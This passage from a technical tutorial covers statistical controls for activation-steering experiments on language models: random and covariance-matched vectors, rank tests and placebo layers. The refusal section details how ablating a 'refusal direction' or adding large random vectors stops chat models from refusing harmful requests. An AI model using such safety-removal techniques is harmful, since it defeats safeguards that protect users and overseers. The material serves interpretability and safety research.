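2. Draw a list z of independent standard normal numbers, one for each dimension. Such a list is equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1.
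3. Scale it to the size of the real intervention: r = ‖αv‖ z/‖z‖. If the steering vector differs between positions, scale each position separately.
4. Add r at the same layer and positions, on the same test prompts, with the same sampling settings, and compute its average effect.
5. Repeat with K fresh random vectors, keeping each one fixed across all the prompts.
6. Report all K effects alongside the effect of the steering vector.

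Using more prompts cannot make up for using too few random vectors. Running one random vector on a thousand prompts gives a precise estimate of that vector's effect, but does not show how much the effect varies from one random vector to another.

The average over random vectors can also mislead. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely, so if one raises a score by as much as the other lowers it, the average will be near zero even when the individual effects are large. The average mainly measures the effect of disturbance regardless of direction, so the spread is a better indication of how easily a random direction could match the steering vector by chance.

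A rank test turns the comparison into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls at least as strong)/(K + 1)

If the steering vector were just another random draw, each of the K + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the steering vector would come first with probability 1/(K + 1). Counting the steering vector itself in the numerator keeps the p-value above zero. If a change in either direction would count as a success, the test should compare absolute effects.

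In this formula, the number of controls determines the smallest possible p-value. With ten controls, the minimum is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the steering vector beats all of them easily. With twenty, it is 1/21, or 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Testing several hypotheses requires even more controls. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 controls from each of three families, for a minimum p-value of 1/101. Their correction for three tests tripled this to about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They then drew 320 from each family, which lowered the corrected minimum to 3/321, or 0.0093.

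### Directions that the network ignores

A small p-value shows that the steering vector is not a typical random direction. This is a modest conclusion, because the vector is built from real activations, which do not look random either. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.75 between randomly chosen text activations in the middle layers of a model called UniAR, compared with an average of zero for random directions. The network learned to process activations from a small part of the space, which is one reason most random directions may do little.

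Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the smallest GPT-2 model's activation at the last token of a short text and gradually rotated it in a random direction, keeping its norm constant. The predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This region around a real activation, where the output stays nearly constant, is called an activation plateau. Artificial starting points drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* describes the same pattern on the way from one real input to another, where the output changes little for most of the distance and then jumps suddenly.

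Adding a vector at right angles to an activation turns it by 40 degrees when the relative strength is tan 40°, or 0.84. A random vector with a relative strength of 0.16 turns the activation by only 9 degrees. If a larger model had plateaus of similar width, that vector would leave the activation deep inside one and have no effect, and a steering vector could have a larger effect just by leaving the plateau sooner.

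Heimersheim suspected that plateaus reflect error correction. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must tolerate small overlaps between them, so later layers may suppress weak signals. A random vector has a small component along each of many features, and each component may be weak enough to be suppressed. A commenter objected that the results would follow even if the network did not store more features than dimensions. Heimersheim partly agreed but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results. Random controls have the same problem under either explanation.

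### Random vectors that resemble real activations

One remedy is to draw random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations. A researcher collects many activations at the chosen layer, computes their covariance matrix Σ, and finds a matrix L such that Σ = LLᵀ. The researcher then draws a standard normal vector z, multiplies it by L to get a random vector Lz with covariance Σ, and scales Lz to the norm of the steering vector.

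Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others. The first direction accounts for 1% of the expected squared length of an ordinary random vector, but 100/(100 + 99), or about half, of that of a covariance-matched vector.

A control vector is simpler to build by subtracting the activations of one text from those of an unrelated text. Such differences also preserve patterns that a covariance matrix misses, such as clusters. But any single difference may carry a real concept. If one text is about Paris and the other is about tax law, the control may steer the model towards Paris, so researchers need many such pairs.

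Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched artificial one. But going a fraction t of the way from x to y produces (1 − t)x + ty, which also removes part of the original activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim avoided this by adding the difference between two other activations. Over about two million tokens, at layer 6 of the same small model, they found that removing part of the original increased the effect considerably. Without that removal, real differences and covariance-matched ones had nearly the same effect, and covariance-matched ones still had more effect than ordinary random vectors. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result on directions.

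Covariance-matched random vectors also removed most of an apparent anomaly. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random change of the same length, which researchers took as a sign that the reconstruction errors were pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this gap with ordinary random vectors. With covariance-matched ones, it nearly disappeared at layer 6, though the match varied between layers. All the SAE features they tested had more effect than ordinary random directions, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched ones depended on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

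A vector that matches the covariance of real activations can still be unrealistic in other ways. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations in small steps and marked the point where the final layer's response rose most steeply. Synthetic activations built from SAE features seemed realistic in this test of sensitivity, but they lacked plateaus like those around real activations. The directions along which activations vary most also need not be those to which the model is most sensitive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the top 15 directions of each kind in a Qwen model steered for sentiment, using curvature to measure sensitivity. The two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would.

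Controls can also resemble the steering vector too closely. Besides ordinary random vectors, Luo and colleagues drew controls from the eight directions along which activations varied most. They built a third family by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive, then recomputing the steering vector. They scaled all three families as before, by their effect on neutral text.

| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector | 95th percentile of effect, relative to steering vector | Controls at least as strong |
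|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 0.014 | 56% | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight directions | 0.338 | 91% | 0 of 320 |
| Randomly swapped pairs | 0.577 | 97% | 4 of 320 |

The steering vector outperformed every control in the first two families, but by a much smaller margin in the second. Random directions within eight dimensions would have cosines with the steering vector this widely spread only if roughly nine-tenths of its squared length lay in those dimensions. An ordinary random vector, spread over all 5,120 dimensions, has almost none of its squared length in those eight.

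Against the third family, the p-value was (1 + 4)/321, or 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01. But the four controls with stronger effects than the steering vector all had cosines above 0.80 with it. They were nearly copies of the steering vector, so their stronger effects are only weak evidence against its direction. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines of such controls along with their effects, which requires no further runs of the model.

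### Controls in later work

Researchers have adopted these improvements unevenly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a random direction with the same magnitude as the real intervention at each position, which is essentially the GPT-2-XL control. Raj drew 20 vectors from each of three families: ordinary vectors of equal norm, vectors remade from shuffled labels, and vectors matched on how much they disrupt unrelated output. Because 20 draws are few, Raj treats comparisons with the extremes of each family as descriptive rather than significance tests.

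In their main analysis, Gao and colleagues subtracted a background calculated from only five ordinary random vectors. They used ten covariance-matched vectors as controls for a narrower claim, that a small part of their steering vector caused the preference for particular answer letters. That part held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect, more than the covariance-matched controls did. The rest of the vector retained only 1.0% of the effect.

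This split exposes a weakness in norm matching. Most of the steering vector's length, which set the size of the random controls, had almost no influence on the measured effect. If a researcher removed the inactive part, the steering vector would work almost as well, but the matching random vectors would be only about two-fifths as long and would disturb the model less, so the control would be less strict.

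## Refusal: ablation, addition and random vectors that also change behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a useful test case because researchers can both suppress it on harmful requests and induce it on harmless ones. Random vectors did little in most of the experiments above, but in refusal experiments they can produce the change a researcher is looking for.

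### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which gave them a large set of candidate directions.

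For each model, they used separate validation prompts to choose the candidate direction whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful requests. Adding the direction also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it on harmless prompts had to leave the next-token predictions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply block the words that begin a refusal.

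For the ablation test, they removed the direction at every layer and token position so that later layers could not write it back. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose from 3% to 85%. For the addition test, they added the vector only at the layer it came from and at its original length, so harmless activations moved by the average distance between the two groups. The models then refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

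Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If the model still refuses without it, refusal did not depend on it. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient. If adding it to the activations on a harmless request produces a refusal, the model needed nothing else from a harmful prompt. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it can be necessary but not sufficient if refusal also depends on something else in the harmful prompt.

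Arditi and colleagues' results qualify their conclusion that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. After ablation, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests in another test set, but to only 4.4% when the prompt included the model's default safety instructions. Something other than this direction evidently still kept the model from answering. Llama-3 70B barely met the condition for sufficiency on the validation prompts, where its average score corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, far below the scores of the Gemma models.

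Other directions also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and these produced refusal slightly better in most models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the same two interventions only to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, and explicitly not to establish that refusal works through them.

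### The controls behind the claim

Arditi and colleagues report no random-direction control for either ablating or adding the refusal direction. They did use random text as a control when they studied a nonsense string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. Appending that string to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction, whereas random strings of the same length left it strong.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested whether ablation reduced the models' capabilities. Average losses on standard benchmarks were below one percentage point, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, where every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a typical refusal sentence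 when asked, which shows that the ablation had not simply blocked those words.

None of these checks shows whether another disturbance of the same size would also end refusal. The limit on KL divergence comes closest, but it applies to harmless prompts, where activations have only a small component along the refusal direction, so ablation changes them much less than on harmful prompts.

The missing control matters little for the addition test, since random noise is very unlikely to produce output describing yoga as dangerous. It matters more for the ablation test, where noise could produce the same result. The usual random control is also weakest for the ablation test.

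### Why ablating a random direction is a weak control

Let û be a random unit vector in d dimensions. On average, ablating it removes this much of an activation's squared norm:

E[(h·û)²] = ‖h‖²/d

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared norm, or about 0.024%. In the earlier worked example, the activation had a norm of 100 and a component of 16 along the real direction. That direction therefore accounted for 2.56% of the squared norm, about 105 times as much as a random one.

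Matching norms cannot fix this, because the ablation formula first scales the vector to length one. Making a random vector ten times longer doesn't change the component it removes. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "equal norm" how much an ablation control disturbs the model.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested direction specificity for 472 combinations of a concept and a model, with ten random directions for each. Ablating the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by an average of 66.3%, and the median ratio of this effect to that of ablating a random direction was about 2,552. Ablating a random direction in d dimensions should remove about 1/d of the separation, so with 4,096 dimensions the expected ratio is 0.663 × 4,096, or about 2,716. The observed ratio therefore mostly reflects the number of dimensions, and the 66.3%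 is the informative figure.

Ablating a random direction can also change a model's responses. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablating a fitted direction reduced a behaviour called derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailing responses, though it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50. This is better evidence than a control that changes nothing, because the intervention did reach the output. But a tiny change can replace one word early in a response and alter everything after it, so the number of changed responses does not show that the two ablations disturbed the model by similar amounts.

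*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is unusually clear about this weakness. It studies models that behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. During that training, the researchers removed a small subspace at three layers, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the random subspace barely reduced the misbehaviour, leaving its rate at 27.5%. The researchers point out that the random subspace held far less of the activations' squared norm. The comparison therefore cannot show whether this particular subspace matters or whether removing any subspace the model uses heavily would have a similar effect. They did not run a control matched for squared norm, which could distinguish the two. They also drew only one random subspace, so repeating the training three times did not show how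 much the result varies between random subspaces.

### Matching what the ablation removes

A fairer control removes as much as the real ablation does. One way to build it is to mix a direction that holds more than the required amount with one that holds less:

1. Compute m, the average of (h·r̂)² on the test prompts, where r̂ is the refusal direction at length one.
2. Remove the refusal component from a large set of activations, and find the principal directions of what remains. These are the eigenvectors of the average of hhᵀ.
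3. Choose one such direction, a, with an average squared component A greater than m, and another, b, with an average B smaller than m.
4. Ablate u = a cos θ + b sin θ, where cos²θ = (m − B)/(A − B).
5. Repeat with many different pairs.

The average squared component along u is then A cos²θ + B sin²θ, which equals m. If m is 256, A is 1,000 and B is 2, cos²θ is 254/998, or about 0.25. The control direction is at right angles to the refusal direction, but ablating it removes just as much. If the real ablation covers every layer, the control has to be matched separately at each layer.

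Squared norm and variance differ when all activations share a large component along the direction. Setting that component to zero then shifts every activation away from its usual range, which can itself be destructive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that directional ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. Setting the component to its average avoids that shift, and the control should then match the variance along the direction instead of the squared norm.

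A learned direction can hold much more of the variance than a random one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, while the averages for random directions ranged from 0.049% to 0.259%. In each set, the learned direction held more than any of 500 random directions. The study also includes a better comparison, a direction learned from shuffled labels, and removing it left the classifier's performance largely unchanged.

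Another option is to ablate many random directions together. Removing k directions from a d-dimensional space removes k/d of the squared norm, so matching 2.56% in 4,096 dimensions requires about 105 directions. This matches the amount removed but spreads the loss over directions that the network may barely use. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a version that avoids this problem with SAE features. It adds other features from the same pool to the ablation set in random order, until the vector they would remove has nearly the same norm as the one removed by the target features. This separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

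### Random vectors that unlock refused requests

Adding a random vector avoids the problem of removing too little, because the researcher sets the vector's size directly. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale with models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 families, which normally refuse harmful requests. In the 2026 revision, random steering raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. In the first version, the range was 2% to 27%.

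In the full test, the researchers applied 1,000 random directions per model to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They added each vector at a middle layer to every token except special markers. The vector's norm was 0.75 times the average activation norm in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 times in Qwen 2.5 7B. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers told it to count incoherent answers as safe, so the rates do not include gibberish. People who checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful agreed on 94.

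These are strong interventions. A relative strength of 0.75 turns a typical activation by about 37 degrees, close to the 40 degrees at which random rotations began to change the output of the smallest GPT-2 model. These vectors may therefore work partly by pushing activations off a plateau. The first version of the paper used even larger vectors in its full test, up to twice the activation norm, and found an overall compliance rate of 17% for Llama-3 8B. The later test also used a different layer and a newer Llama model, so strength alone may not explain its lower rates.

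Korznikov and colleagues also steered with 1,000 SAE features, many of which represent harmless concepts. On a single harmful request, these features raised compliance by one to four percentage points more than random vectors did, but across all 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, the compliance rate was 4.6% for both. A researcher who tested only a "brand identity" feature might have concluded that the concept of brands weakens refusal. General disturbance is a better explanation, because random vectors had the same overall effect.

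Individual vectors varied widely around these averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests. Suppose a researcher steers that model towards ambition, at the same layer and strength, and it complies with five of the requests. The rank test described earlier gives a p-value of (1 + 387)/1,001, or about 0.39. If the researcher had compared the result only with the unsteered model, which complied with none, it would have looked like a finding about ambition.

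In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, ablating the refusal direction raised Llama-3 8B's rate of unsafe answers by 82 percentage points, far more than random vectors did in any of these tests. The two studies used different judges and different kinds of intervention, so the comparison is rough, but disturbance alone is very unlikely to account for a gap this large.

### Overlap with refusal

Random vectors are unlikely to work by happening to reduce the activation's component along the refusal direction. At norm 75, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1.2 along that direction. Korznikov and colleagues also checked the 30 SAE features that made the model comply with the most requests. These features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, and the most effective one, which worked on 35 requests, had a cosine of 0.005.

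A random vector could still reduce the refusal component indirectly, by changing what later layers write. The nonsense string that Arditi and colleagues studied changed only the prompt, yet later layers wrote much less of the refusal direction. Measuring the refusal component a few layers after the intervention would help show whether a random vector has this effect.

Overlap with the refusal direction is a much more serious possibility for contrastive vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy in six models, using harmful requests with a prompt designed to weaken refusal. In five of the models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction correlated with the vector's effect on compliance at between −0.92 and −0.95, but in the smallest model the correlation was only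 0.15. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the effect.

These vectors therefore carried a second concept, which a random control would have missed. This explanation is incomplete, however, because *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety. When the researchers instead removed a direction trained for this purpose, they preserved both the model's safety and the intended effect.

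### Why disturbance can look like a changed value

If an unsteered model refuses every harmful request, a random vector can only raise its compliance rate above 0% or leave it unchanged. When an outcome can move in either direction, the effects of a random vector and its reverse tend to cancel out. They cannot cancel out here, so even random vectors consistently shift the model towards harmful behaviour.

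Refusal may also be a thin layer over what the model learned earlier. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) measured the probability that the unsteered model assigned to different responses. It assigned higher probability to harmful responses from steered models than to refusals, which they took as a sign that safety training hides harmful behaviour without removing it. They link this to earlier evidence that such training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If so, a disturbance only has to change the opening words for the model to continue fluently with a harmful response, and it does not have to give the model a new aim.

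One test by Arditi and colleagues fits this account. They asked Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject. With the refusal direction removed, it picked the same three as before, including one for instructions to make a petrol bomb, though the reasons it gave no longer made sense. This is only one example, and a model's answers about itself are poor evidence of its behaviour. Still, the intervention changed how the model responded to harmful requests without changing which ones it selected for rejection.

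The refusal direction may not represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that it also distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse. They accept that it could represent "harm" or "danger". Ablating it might then stop the model from detecting that a request is harmful, much as subtracting the cheese vector seems to have hidden the cheese from the mouse. A model that does not detect harm and one that detects it but no longer avoids it will give the same answer to a harmful request.

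### A random plane and a drift towards English

Vu and Nguyen report a random control that appears to contradict *The Rogue Scalpel*. Their method rotates the part of an activation that lies in a chosen two-dimensional plane and leaves the rest unchanged. A full turn in a plane built from refusal directions took models from refusal to compliance and back. When the plane was built from two random directions instead, the behaviour of five of six models barely changed. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behaved erratically, and its answers were often incoherent or irrelevant.

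The size of the disturbance probably explains much of the difference. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains about 2/4,096 of an activation's squared norm, or a length of 2.2 for an activation of norm 100. Rotating that part can move the activation by at most twice that length, or 4.4, whereas the random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B moved it by 75. Vu and Nguyen repeat the rotation before every attention and feed-forward component, so small changes can accumulate. Their control still has the same weakness as ablating a random direction, because each rotation changes the activation very little. It does show that the rotation procedure itself is harmless in most models.

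They also tried planes with one random direction and one refusal direction. Control over refusal became weaker and less smooth in most models but remained strong in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the angles that produced refusal shifted. This comparison is more demanding because the plane still holds much of the relevant activation. The results suggest that the second direction matters more in some models than in others.

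Random vectors can also change behaviour that involves no safeguard, such as language choice. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from Chinese to English, which reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%. A random vector of equal norm reduced it only to 86.6%. In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also shifted the output substantially towards English. Srivastav concludes that specificity should be judged against a model's background sensitivity, since random vectors cannot be assumed to have no effect.

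These models seem to fall back on English when disturbed. Ablating the language direction at the last layer of the 2B model cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%, which Srivastav interprets as a fallback to English rather than as proof that the model needs that direction to represent language. The same tendency may make steering towards English look more effective than it is. Across all the layers and strengths tested in Qwen 3.5-9B, steering towards English produced the right language without heavy repetition in 82.5% of outputs, compared with 6.6% for steering towards Chinese. These figures do not subtract the success rate of random vectors.

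Some outcomes have no such default that random vectors can easily produce. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies when models decline to answer, including when a question is ambiguous or beyond their knowledge. Increasing the strength of random vectors caused no clear systematic change in how often the models abstained, although this control used only one run.

### Measuring against the model's own sensitivity

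The same steering result can therefore mean different things in different models. One remedy is to express the effect in units of the variation that random vectors produce in that model:

standardised effect = (steering effect − mean control effect)/standard deviation of control effects

Suppose a steering vector raises harmful compliance by 10 percentage points in each of two models. In the first model, random vectors raise it by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the steering vector's standardised effect is (10 − 0)/1 = 10. In the second, random vectors raise it by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the standardised effect is (10 − 5)/4 = 1.25. The steering vector's effect is clearly larger than that of a random disturbance only in the first model.

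*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tests a similar correction, which divides steering effects by the spread of each model's controls. This reduced the differences between models by a factor of 2.2 to 5.2 on three psychological tests but increased them on a fourth. Standard deviations also summarise compliance rates poorly when those rates start at zero, because most random vectors then have small effects and a few have large ones. For refusal, the steering vector's rank among many random vectors of the same strength is a safer measure.

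## Fact editing and the placebo layer

A random-vector control changes an intervention's direction but keeps its location. Researchers can also keep the kind of intervention and move it to a location where it should have little effect if their hypothesis is right. The best-known argument for this control comes from research on editing facts in language models, where edits worked at the layers that seemed to store a fact and also at almost every other layer.

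### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
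3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its recorded value and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, most of the effect came from the feed-forward components, which process each token separately. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

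Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single feed-forward component, a method they called ROME. In 7,500 tests with false facts, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The edits left most facts about similar subjects unchanged. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to the peak that causal tracing had found. They took this agreement as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

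But they had compared averages, which cannot show whether a fact that traces to layer 5 is easier to edit at layer 5 than a fact that traces to layer 18.

### Editing the other layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, and traced each one. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last. Their main measure was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

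rewrite score = (p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing had located many of the facts in layers well outside the range that researchers usually edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers.

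Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in edit success each factor explains:

| Measure of success | Layer edited | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Score on paraphrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |

The first row is weak evidence about tracing. Edits nearly always worked at eight of the nine layers, so most of the variance must come from failures at the remaining one, which left little for tracing to predict. The paraphrase scores are a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of their variance unexplained, but tracing explained only an additional 2.4 percentage points.

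The result held in other conditions. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores. That maximum came from a task they designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. They found the same pattern in a separate analysis of 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. GPT-2 XL and a second dataset gave similar results.

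Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, rather than where an edit would best change its answer. Information builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at a middle layer is not good evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

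### From weights to activations

These experiments changed weights, whereas steering leaves the weights alone. The difference is smaller than it seems. ROME replaces a weight matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the component's output becomes

(W + abᵀ)x = Wx + (b·x)a

The edited component therefore adds the vector a to its usual output, scaled by b·x, which is large when the subject is present and small otherwise. This is steering by addition with a coefficient that depends on the input.

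In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that intervening on a single activation direction can closely reproduce ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. They also showed how such an intervention can succeed in a part of the model that plays no role in recalling the fact.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a prompt about Paris and −1 for a prompt about Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but a negative value would make the model answer "Rome". A researcher picks the direction (1, 1)/√2 and changes the Paris activation, (1, 0), so that its component along that direction matches that of the Rome activation, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1), so the model answers "Rome". The intervention has turned a difference that the model ignores into a negative value on a coordinate that was 0 for both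 prompts, which can be mistaken for evidence that this direction stores the city.

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the rewrite scores of their fact-editing interventions fell below 0.001. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion because all the information at a token position must pass through it. But a vector added to the residual stream can still override what the model would have computed, since every later layer receives the changed activation.

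### Placebo layers, positions and timing

A claim about location should be tested at other locations. Besides a placebo layer, researchers can try a placebo position, a token that should not matter, such as a word unrelated to the subject of a fact. They can also use placebo timing, applying the intervention only at a stage when it should have no effect, such as while the model processes the prompt or while it generates its answer.

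Suppose a researcher argues that a vector changes a model's goal because the model represents its goals at layer 20. If the same recipe works equally well at layer 5, the vector still changes the behaviour, and still does so better than random vectors. But the claim that layer 20 is special fails, along with any argument that relied on it. The model may still represent its goals at layer 20, and it may be possible to change information where it isn't stored, but then the steering result was not evidence of where the goals are represented.

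A null result at the placebo site shows that the procedure does not produce the effect wherever a researcher applies it. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models guess a drug's type from the ending of its name, steering at layer 8 flipped 84% of answers one way and 76% the other. A random direction at layer 8, which tests whether the choice of direction matters, had almost no effect. A direction learned at layer 23, which tests whether the layer matters, also had almost no effect. But the researchers chose layer 23 because they already knew that its effects were weak, so a null result there was likely.

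Some placebo tests are too easy to pass. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies how audio-language models use tone of voice, swaps activations between recordings at the position where the model gives its answer. At layer 1, the placebo layer, the swap had almost no effect, whereas at layer 26 it had a clear effect in one model. But after one layer, the answer position has had little chance to collect information from the rest of the input, so there is little to swap, and the result rules out little beyond damage from the swap itself. Swapping every position at the later layer gives better evidence that the answer position matters, because it could also move the answer, but not consistently in the expected direction.

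The distance between layers also matters, because a vector added at layer 19 is still in the residual stream at layer 20. Success at a neighbouring layer is therefore expected and refutes only a very narrow claim. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) registered a prediction that steering a model towards calm would help most near layer 21 on a set of hacking challenges. Instead, the average gains at layers 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 were 0.6, 2.3, 0.5, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, and all the intervals included zero. If there was an effect, it covered a broad band of layers.

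Applying "the same intervention" at another layer can also mean either reusing the original vector or building a new one from that layer's activations. A vector moved from layer 20 to layer 5 may fail only because the two layers represent the same concept with different directions, so a new vector built from layer 5's activations is a fairer test of location. In either case, the researcher should match the vector's strength relative to the activation norm, which differs between layers.

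### The most readable layer

Many researchers train a probe at each layer and steer at the layer where the probe reads the concept most accurately. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their probes read emotion best at layer 27. They built a joy vector for each layer where they steered, added it at a relative strength of 0.12, and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that the output expressed joy.

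| Layers steered | Change with joy vector | Change with random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | −0.10 |

At layer 27, the most readable layer, the joy vector did no better than a random one. Wang and colleagues describe the gap between layer 27 and the middle layers as 26-fold, but this compares one layer with four. The ratio between single layers is about seven, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is the model's last, so there were no later layers for the change to affect.

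Readability is still sometimes a useful guide. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by a score, d′, and steers only at the top-ranked ones. For vectors averaged over token positions, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, with 5 steered runs instead of 110. For vectors built from the prompt alone, the median was 80%, and the top-ranked layer was sometimes far from the best.

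### When the placebo gets a worse vector

A failure at the placebo site can be misleading if the researcher put less work into the intervention there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment on a related model, Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads and compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the usual mean-difference vectors, the chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect. This would normally have counted as a convincing placebo test.

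Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full set, and the probes had not been especially accurate on any of those five.

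The original gap may have arisen because the random heads had poor vectors, since a mean difference is a noisy estimate at heads where true and false answers are hard to tell apart. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have a special role in how the model scores given answers. But their success in free text was not evidence that truthfulness is located there. An intervention at a placebo site needs the same effort as one at the real site, including any optimisation.

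### Steering an agent only while it writes

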